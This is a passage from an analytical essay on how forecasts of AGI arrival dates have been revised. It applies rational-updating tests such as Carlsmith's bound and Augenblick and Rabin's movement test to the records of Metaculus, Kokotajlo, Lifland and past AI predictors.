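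A move from 10% to 50% should therefore happen at most one time in five. The same limit applies to a fall from 90% to 50%, because the probability that the claim is false then rises from 10% to 50%. Carlsmith's version of the rule is that nobody should think their probability is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold.

He applies it to his own forecast. In 2021 he published a 5% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. His earlier estimate implied that such a large increase had less than a 50% chance. He accepts that new evidence might have justified the change, but suspects the first number was just wrong.

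A rational forecaster can have a one-in-five chance of moving from 10% to 50% on a claim, so a single rise of that size is weak evidence of irrationality. It is even weaker if someone picked the case because of the rise. If a rational forecaster starts at 10% on five unrelated claims, one can be expected to reach 50%, and people will write about that one. AI timelines attract so much attention partly because they have moved so far.

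The bound is stricter for very small probabilities. A forecaster who gave "AGI by 2030" a 1% chance in 2020 and 25% in 2026 has made a revision that should happen at most 4% of the time, even though it is smaller in absolute terms than a revision from 10% to 50%.

### Movement and uncertainty

The p/q bound uses only a probability's starting value and how high it gets. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the whole path. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Its main result is that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals their expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain.

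For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25% before the first toss, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two outcomes of the first toss are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

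The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from a to b, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b).

For a martingale, the expected value of b is a, so the right-hand side averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin call this difference excess movement. It is positive when a probability moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away.

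Suppose an invented forecaster gives "AGI by 2040" 10%, then 25%, 20% and 50%.

| Step | Movement | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.1875 | 0.120 |
| 25% to 20% | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.1600 | −0.025 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.0900 | 0.1600 | 0.2500 | 0.180 |
| Whole sequence | 0.115 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

The forecaster moved a good deal and ended up less certain than at the start, so the excess is 0.115 + 0.16 = 0.275. Theory predicts an excess of zero on average, but individual cases can be far from zero. With the right kind of news, a rational forecaster can follow this exact path up to 15% of the time, which is the product of the maximum probabilities for the three steps (40%, 94% and 40%).

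Waiting for the outcome wouldn't settle it either. A final move from 50% to 0% or 100% would add 0.25 of movement, for a total of 0.365. According to Augenblick and Rabin, a single completed sequence that starts at 10% must accumulate movement of about 1.64 before one can reject rationality with 95% confidence. That would take seven swings of 50 percentage points.

A large set of sequences is more informative, because chance excesses and shortfalls cancel. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the test, or about 27 sequences like the invented one, each about a separate event. They also found that moderate random noise in the reported probabilities, or rounding to the nearest 5%, has little effect.

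The test is poor at detecting forecasters who start from the wrong probability, which is the usual suspicion about AI timelines. In simulations with 100 sequences, it detected moderate overreaction to news 62% of the time. When forecasters updated perfectly but started at 60% where 50% was right, it detected the error 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Checking whether the average revision was zero detected the same error 52% of the time. The test could also miss a slow drift, since someone whose probability rose from 10% to 90% in one-point steps would have an excess of only 0.008, even if each step was easy to predict.

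Revisions to expected dates are harder to test than revisions to probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any sequence of expected values can be very likely for some rational forecaster. To judge whether an expected date has moved too much, we also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was about it.

### What real forecasts show

Augenblick and Rabin ran the movement test on almost 600,000 probability forecasts by 3,408 volunteers about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement in the volunteers' forecasts was 20% greater than their reduction in uncertainty. Random reporting error would have had to be implausibly large to produce this difference. Excess movement was also a stable trait, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year among people who forecast more often than average.

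Betting markets came much closer to the theory. On Betfair, a British exchange, the odds on nearly 300,000 sports events moved 4.6% too much, and most of that excess disappeared when the researchers dropped very small trades. A baseball website's algorithm predicted the winner during a game, and its probabilities moved about 7% too little. The algorithm was still well calibrated, because it based its probabilities on how often teams had won from similar positions. A forecaster can be well calibrated without revising sensibly, and vice versa.

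Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, found the opposite fault in forecasts of single values, such as economic growth, energy use and the price of oil. The forecasters apparently took in news too slowly. If such forecasts use all the available information, one revision shouldn't predict the next, but in 50 of 51 tests revisions were positively correlated, so an upward revision tended to precede another.

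The two results may be compatible. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, they will revise their forecasts too much after one impressive product launch and too little after years of steady progress. The general pattern doesn't establish which error is greater in AI timelines.

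Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that when there are only a few forecasts of each event, combining revisions across events gives a more powerful test of whether forecasts are rational. This works for inflation in successive years, but AGI can arrive only once. The nearest substitute is a large collection of forecasts about separate AI milestones.

### Should forecasters jump further now?

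Many people conclude from repeated revisions that forecasters should adopt the forecast they expect to end up with, instead of moving towards it in small steps. If forecasters shorten their timelines after every new model, and they expect more new models, they should shorten their timelines now.

Carlsmith makes the most careful version of this argument, though he applies it to the risk of catastrophe rather than to dates. Suppose you are 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart", and you would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't. Your risk estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Carlsmith thinks many people would say something like 10%, because the future model doesn't feel real to them yet, and then raise their estimate sharply when it arrives as they predicted. His own 5% estimate had this problem. He had given a 65% chance that sufficiently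 advanced AI would exist by 2070, so the 5% implied that he would be 92% confident of a good outcome when he saw such a system. On reflection, he didn't expect to be that confident.

This argument applies to dates too. It is a good one when forecasters can say what they expect to see and how they would respond, but it is much weaker as a reason to extend a trend in the forecasts. Readers of Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the trend in March 2023. One fitted a straight line to the Metaculus community's date for general AI and found that it was getting earlier by 5.5 years per year. At that rate, the predicted date would meet the present on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023. The question was still open after both dates. Another reader had pointed out that the forecasts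 had moved later throughout 2021, so the result depended heavily on where the line began.

Carlsmith also warns against the slogan "just update all the way". If a candidate's chances have risen to 95%, updating to 100% would ignore the 5% chance of losing. A commenter on Leong's post replied that most people had no way to update earlier, because GPT-4's publicity before its release looked much like that for IBM's Watson, which had disappointed. People could only tell the difference by using GPT-4 themselves.

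A rational forecaster can also make a long run of revisions in one direction. Suppose that AGI will arrive by 2040 unless progress stalls, and that the chance of a stall is 10% in each of the 14 years from 2026. The rational probability of AGI by 2040 starts at 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. It rises after every year without a stall, reaching 39% after five such years. The chance of five rises in a row is 59%. An observer who assumed that rises and falls were equally likely would put that chance at 3% and conclude that the forecaster was irrational. But the forecaster would be wrong to raise the probability before those years had passed, because each rise is justified only by another year without a stall, and a stall the next year could still send the probability to zero.

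Unlike that forecaster, real forecasters don't know exactly how the world works. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) simulated rational forecasters who had to learn how US interest rates behave as data came in. They began in 1951 with the reasonable belief that rates tend to stay near a stable level, as they mostly had under the gold and silver standards. Rates then rose for decades before falling for decades. The simulated forecasters made persistent errors in the same direction, much like those of real professionals, and could still be far from the truth after 70 years of learning. This pattern vanished when the researchers centred the starting beliefs on the right answer.

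Forecasters learn quickly when the same pattern repeats often, as with the seasons. The arrival of AGI offers almost no such repetition, so rational forecasters who began with dates that were too late might well spend many years moving them earlier.

Forecasters can be rational in this sense and still give biased dates, since the simulated forecasters were biased for decades. A run of earlier and earlier AI dates is therefore decent evidence that the first ones were too late. How much too late is harder to tell, and past revisions may be a poor guide. Farmer and colleagues cite a finding by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its predictions of new data worse, even though those revisions had seemed to predict errors in the old data.

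The run is also no more impressive when many forecasters move together. If three people independently raised their probabilities for three unrelated claims from 10% to 50%, the bound for all three would be one in 125. If a thousand people raise their probabilities for the same claim by that much after seeing the same new model, the bound is still one in five. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this in their statistics by treating forecasts of the same event as related, so they had 291 events to learn from rather than 600,000 separate pieces of evidence.

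A record of what the forecaster expected beforehand can distinguish a predictable revision from a justified one. Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines in November 2026 because of an apparent speed-up that was unexpected given their stated beliefs, so they could not have already accounted for it. We cannot use a rule about revisions to judge whether those beliefs were sensible, and would have to examine their model instead.

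## How published timelines have moved since 2018

Published timelines shortened quickly between 2020 and 2023, mostly lengthened during 2025, and shortened again in 2026. Three of the longest records belong to the crowd platform Metaculus and to Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on the *AI 2027* scenario. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) collects both forecasters' past statements of their median dates for AGI. By AGI they now mean "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

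| Date of forecast | Metaculus, first general AI | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | | 2030 | |
| 2021 | | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| March 2023 | about 2033 | | |
| January 2024 | | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around January 2025 | July 2031 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | | 2030 | 2035 |
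| January 2026 | November 2033 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| February to April 2026 | April 2033 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | | |

### The Metaculus medians

Sarma and colleagues summarise the change in Metaculus forecasts as a move from about 50 years away to about five. Most of the change happened early. The Decoder reported that the median for the easier question, on "weakly general" AI, moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. It has since moved later, to September 2027.

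The median forecast on the harder question, about the first general AI system, has moved both earlier and later. In March 2023 the median date was about ten years away. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, reported that it moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. It was April 2033 in a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles at March 2028 and October 2036.

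If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, the median would have moved 12 months later during 2025. It moved 28 months later, so the crowd had become more sceptical. It then moved three years earlier in well under a year. Comparing only the first and last of these dates would show the median moving eight months earlier since the start of 2025, and would miss both of the much larger moves.

### Two forecasters who kept records

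Kokotajlo's largest revision came in 2020, when his median moved from about 2050 to 2030. The published history does not include a reason for the change. The two dates may not be comparable, because the 2050 figure is a guess based on a 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while the 2030 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. By the end of 2022, when he joined OpenAI, his median was 2027. It stayed there for two years, then moved later throughout 2025. In January 2026 his median was December 2030, close to his 2020 estimate.

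In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines from people in AI safety because he thought the field tended to attract those who already expected AGI soon. A year later he moved his median from 2060 to 2050, because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on MATH and MMLU, two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He later moved it to 2038, probably in large part because of GPT-4 and other fast progress. By April 2025 his median was 2031, partly because the model he was building for *AI 2027* gave earlier dates than he had expected. Corrections to that model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, then moved his median to 2033, and a new model moved it to 2035.

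Forecast dates can depend heavily on modelling choices. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had. Much of the difference came from the newer model's assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

In the winter of 2025–26, newspapers overstated how much the *AI 2027* team's forecasts had changed. The scenario is set in the year its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their medians. Several articles compared that year with the output of the team's new model, and one also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. This made the revision look larger than it was, because Kokotajlo's median had already been 2028 when the scenario came out. Some articles also presented the default output on the team's website as Kokotajlo's view,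 although it used Lifland's settings.

In April 2026, by contrast, both forecasters brought their TED-AI medians forward by about 1.5 years, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues also pointed to the commercial success of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, whose annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had become only slightly shorter, though a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

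The November revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### Why so many people changed direction together

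FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared 15 sets of forecasts, from 13 individuals, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, a company that builds AI forecasting tools. Most moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, most of those who revised moved later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The comparison is rough because FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates and, as it acknowledges, its definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labour, only loosely fits what some of the people included were forecasting. It also covers only people who publish revisions, who may be more likely to publish when they have changed their minds.

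Forecasters had plausible reasons for each change in direction. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's first reasoning models caused much of the excitement in early 2025. Many people hoped that training AI on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make it better at messier work such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also worked out that over two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think for longer. AI companies could not repeat such a large increase in thinking time because there weren't enough chips.

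In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt reported how his probabilities for fixed deadlines had changed, which is much easier to interpret than a change in medians. Over roughly the first eight months of 2025, his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%. For the start of 2033, it fell from 50% to 45%. If the yearly chance were constant, eight months without full automation would have lowered the first figure only to about 21%, so most of that fall came from something other than the passage of time.

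Greenblatt lengthened his timeline because he had thought that much larger training runs might produce a jump to eight-hour tasks, and they hadn't. He did so even though AI progress had sped up, with METR's time horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. His update was reasonable, because forecasters should compare events with what they expected rather than with the previous year.

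The mood may have swung further than the evidence justified. 80,000 Hours notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising about twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and that the main models of late 2025 were on that faster trend. In February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released major new models on the same day, it added that both the gloom of late 2025 and the new excitement were probably excessive. Such swings would be expected if people overreact to weak evidence, as they did in the experiment by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler. But 80,000 Hours was describing mood, and people's published median forecasts may move much less.

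The shift in timelines in November 2026 depended heavily on one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff saw confidential material at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR also said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most people who revised their dates therefore relied on METR's judgement and could not check it.

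Critics disagreed about what was wrong with these revisions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought many people were correcting a mistake late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own progress for months. If so, those revisions were predictable, and a rational forecaster would have made them earlier. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

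Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more detailed case for overreaction. METR had attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, it could make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He also doubts the polls in which Anthropic researchers reported working up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which Tadepalli translates into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

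These objections weaken the case for a very large revision, but not the case for a smaller one. Researchers answering the OpenAI question said what they would give up to use current models instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model, so their answers leave out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli also thinks the true speed-up was higher than the survey implies. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, so his view moved in both directions within the month.

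### A panel that answered the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same LEAP panellists repeatedly, so it can tell whether forecasts shifted because panellists changed their minds or because the panel's membership changed. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute also surveys members of the public. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from its first survey, in summer 2025, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040.

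Panellists gave a probability for each level of the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

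New members can't have caused this change, because the comparison leaves them out. The passing of time can't have raised the forecasts either, because the deadline stayed at 2040. But the comparison also leaves out everyone who quit after the first survey, so it could still mislead if people who expected little from AI were more likely to quit.

The panel's shift is small compared with the swings elsewhere, but the dates of the surveys may explain why. The period between them excluded the shortening of early 2025 but included both the later lengthening and the shortening that followed. With only two surveys, we can't distinguish stable views from views that changed and then changed back. Over roughly the same nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved only about half a year earlier, from the end of 2029 to mid-2029, and Lifland's was about mid-2033 at both ends.

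The institute asked for AGI dates only in the second of these surveys, so the surveys don't yet show a trend in those dates. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, in both cases assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Lifland's median at about the same time was 2033, 17 years earlier than the panel experts' median. Definitions can't explain most of this difference, because Lifland's target required more ability. TED-AI has to match top human experts, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional.

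LEAP's definition also requires that the system be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and that most of the panel agree it exists. These stricter conditions could easily add a few years to the forecast. If they added five, almost 12 years would still be unexplained, and more after allowing for the 20% chance the experts give that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

The comparison with Metaculus is less clear because its definition of general AI is easier to meet than LEAP's in one way and harder in another. A single system must pass four tests, and it could pass them all and still be bad at many jobs. But one test is assembling a model car with robot hardware, and LEAP's AGI needs no physical skill. Metaculus users gave a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036, while the LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. For definitions alone to explain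 this gap, AI would probably have to pass the four tests and then take decades to become good and cheap enough at ordinary office work. Some people do expect something like that, but it is a prediction about AI and not just a difference in wording.

The panel's other answers suggest that it does expect a long delay, with AI becoming good at programming fairly soon but taking decades to master every office job. Its median expert thought AI would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect automated AI research to make this delay much shorter. Tadepalli notes that METR's report has no bearing on this dispute, because it covers only the automation of AI research. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely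 about timelines.

### Kokotajlo's 30%

In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. A rational forecaster who gives an event probability p will later raise it to q at most p/q of the time, so we can compare Kokotajlo's later forecasts with that limit.

This assumes that "parity" in 2018 and "AGI" later mean the same thing, which is roughly how he remembers using the terms. He did not publish a probability for 2040 with each new median, so it has to be estimated from the median by assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI. His November 2020 median of 2030 then implies about 75% by the end of 2040, and his December 2022 median of 2027 implies about 94%.

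A rational forecaster could go from 30% to 75% up to 40% of the time, and from 30% to 94% up to 32% of the time, so neither move is surprising. Even a move to complete certainty could happen up to 30% of the time, and no other revision has a lower limit. Someone who starts at 30% can therefore make almost any later revision without looking irrational.

An earlier deadline gives a slightly harder test. If Kokotajlo had spread his 30% evenly over the years to 2040, he would have given AGI by mid-2027 about a 12% chance. By December 2022 he gave it 50%, a rise that should happen at most 24% of the time. Such a rise is still unremarkable, especially since people look up his record because his dates became so early.

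His more recent forecasts need fewer assumptions. In August 2026 he gave TED-AI a 23% chance by the end of 2027, and by November his team's range was 35–65%. The upper limit on the chance of such a rise is between 35% and 66%, depending on where he was in that range. Yet the team's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that prompted the revision. The bound depends only on how far a probability moved, so it doesn't reflect that the forecaster had almost ruled out the news behind the move.

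### Movement without added skill

New members can move a crowd's median by several years. Suppose 1,000 people have median dates spread evenly between 2027 and 2067, so the crowd's median is 2047. If 250 enthusiasts join, all with dates before 2040, the median falls to 2042. On Metaculus, newcomers probably explain little of the three-year move in 2026, because the number of people who had forecast general AI rose only from about 1,800 in February to about 1,900 later in the year. But that number includes people who forecast once and never returned, so the median may depend a good deal on which older members came back to update.

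Forecasters can also change which event they forecast and what conditions they assume. Over the years Kokotajlo has given dates for human parity, a point of no return, AGI, an intelligence explosion and the automation of 99% of remote jobs. In August 2026 his team decided that its forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Previously some members had assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it. This assumption can make a forecast much shorter. If someone thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown, but also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2030, their overall probability of AGI by 2030 is 48%. Their median is then before 2030 under the new rule and after 2030 without it.

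Forecasters also influence one another, and they often say so. Lifland attributes his move to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 chiefly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and when he gave a date of about the end of 2029 he recommended Greenblatt's analysis. All four appear as separate forecasters in FutureSearch's comparison. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another forecaster in the comparison, were among those who wrote a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. FutureSearch's forecasters also met Kokotajlo and Lifland to study their models before *AI 2027* came out, and FutureSearch (2026) found that the *AI 2027* team moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025.

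Learning from well-informed people improves most forecasts, but the resulting agreement should not be counted as new evidence. If Kokotajlo changes his forecast because of Lifland's argument, and a reader then updates because both forecasters have changed theirs, the reader has counted Lifland's argument twice.

Forecasts can change the date of AGI. Sarma and colleagues say that models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. Investors who are convinced by a forecast of early AGI will pay for more chips and researchers, which could make AGI arrive sooner. 80,000 Hours thinks investors' expectations could become decisive around 2032, when a single model might cost $1 trillion or more to train and investors would have to believe that it will replace human labour on a huge scale. An alarming forecast can instead delay AGI. Lifland and colleagues used their November dates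 to argue for a pause, which would make those dates wrong. In either case, the forecast's accuracy would depend partly on how persuasive it was, which has little to do with how well the forecaster understood AI.

### How independent the methods are

Sarma and colleagues trust the move to earlier dates more because expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They call these methods "independent" but say all have serious limitations. They also say that individual forecasters "occasionally" move their forecasts to later dates. When they wrote this in early 2026, Metaculus, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei had all done so during the previous year.

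Agreement between separate forecasting methods is weaker evidence when they rely on the same data, and AI forecasts often rely on METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, and Greenblatt explained most of his revision in terms of it. Panellists in the LEAP survey were told its current value and asked to forecast it.

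An error in METR's data could therefore affect many forecasts at once, but the effect depends on the kind of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's figure of 131 days per doubling since 2023, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about five months. Wrongly assuming that the trend will continue, or misjudging how long a horizon AGI requires, would cause a much larger error, and METR's data cannot rule out either mistake.

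The timing of the revisions also suggests shared influences, though it doesn't prove them. If AI progressed faster than expected, good methods would all move earlier at the same time, even if they were independent. The reversals are stronger evidence. The Metaculus forecast moved later by more than two years in 2025 and earlier by three years in 2026, and Kokotajlo and Lifland changed direction at about the same times. Unless the evidence itself reversed that sharply, at least one of the two moves was too large, and it appeared in all three forecasts at about the same time. Independent methods should overshoot at different times and in different directions.

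Timeline models depend partly on their authors' opinions. The AI Futures Project's model requires several inputs that nobody can measure, such as the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, so each author supplies their own guesses. This is why the same model gave Kokotajlo and Lifland dates several years apart. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues presented six ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and the results all fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the six used Anthropic's internal numbers or METR's interpretation of them, so if the acceleration they indicate turns out to be exaggerated, most of the estimates will be too early.

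The expert surveys are probably the most independent of the three methods, because they reach thousands of researchers who have published at AI conferences, most of whom don't belong to the small circle that writes timeline models. But the surveys' largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed almost everyone. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, three methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and at 0.8 they are equivalent to 1.15. Nobody has measured the correlation, but the shared data, personal links and simultaneous reversals all suggest that it is high. If it is, the agreement that Sarma and colleagues describe is good evidence that something impressed most forecasters at once, but it is only slightly better evidence of when AGI will arrive than the best single method.

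## Long-range predictions that have come due

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. In a 1957 lecture, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed. They expected these machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in the "visible future", which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) takes to mean about ten years. University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* records that Simon and Newell also predicted a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about 30 years later than they predicted.

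Simon (1965), in *The shape of automation for men and management*, predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". No such machines existed by 1985, and an online list of failed predictions now includes this one (AGIRecord, *Herbert A. Simon*). According to Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, one reason for the early optimism may be that some researchers thought it would be fairly easy to find out how the human mind works.

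Other researchers were more cautious. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed 63 of them, and their median forecast was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The figure is crude because Michie apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, but it puts the date in the early 2020s rather than 1985. The predictions people remember may not reflect what most researchers in the field believed.

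### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from the literature. The collection contained 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the median respondent's date in a survey, and the stated year when someone named a year with a 50% chance. He left dates for slightly subhuman or superhuman AI as they were, because the list had about as many of each. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to guess whether the person meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same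 thing, but taking midpoints could place them 50 years apart.

Gaps of 50 years between the resulting dates were common. Still, many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert predictions and failed ones. They had expected this because expert judgement is best where feedback is quick, and AI forecasters get almost no feedback.

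They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and how long they predicted AI would take to arrive. If the law were true, older people would predict much shorter waits, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

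### A misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise, but did have one for predictions based on "expert authority", which roughly meant an expert's intuition without further reasons. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala apparently mistook this column for a list of experts, since it had exactly 62 entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

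Armstrong then repeated the analysis with people sorted by what they did.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" and still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group but the last. We can't tell from the table which group knew most. AGI researchers may expect AI soon because they understand it, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it soon. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this self-selection makes experts' dates too early by decades.

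The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed, because shorter predictions come due sooner, so failed predictions should look shorter than predictions in general. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, three batches of 10-year predictions would have failed, along with two batches of 20-year predictions and one of 30-year predictions. Half of the failures would be 10-year predictions, although these were only a third of the total. AI Impacts uses a similar example to argue that if failed predictions look the same as predictions in general, as Armstrong and Sotala found, recent predictions must come from a different distribution than old ones.

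AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries and added a few predictions, leaving 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits for AI. Only the six made before 1980 stood out, because all six gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance one time in 64.

If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, the median waiting time never shrinks, so forecasters who always put AI 20 years away, as in the joke, aren't necessarily ignoring the evidence. If Simon meant his 20 years as that kind of median, his forecast implied about a 12% chance that AI still wouldn't have arrived by 2026, 61 years later. That would be a poor result but not a disastrous one. If he was 95% sure that AI would arrive by 1985, he gave only a 5% chance to what happened. He stated no probability, so his forecast can't be scored.

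### Records without probabilities

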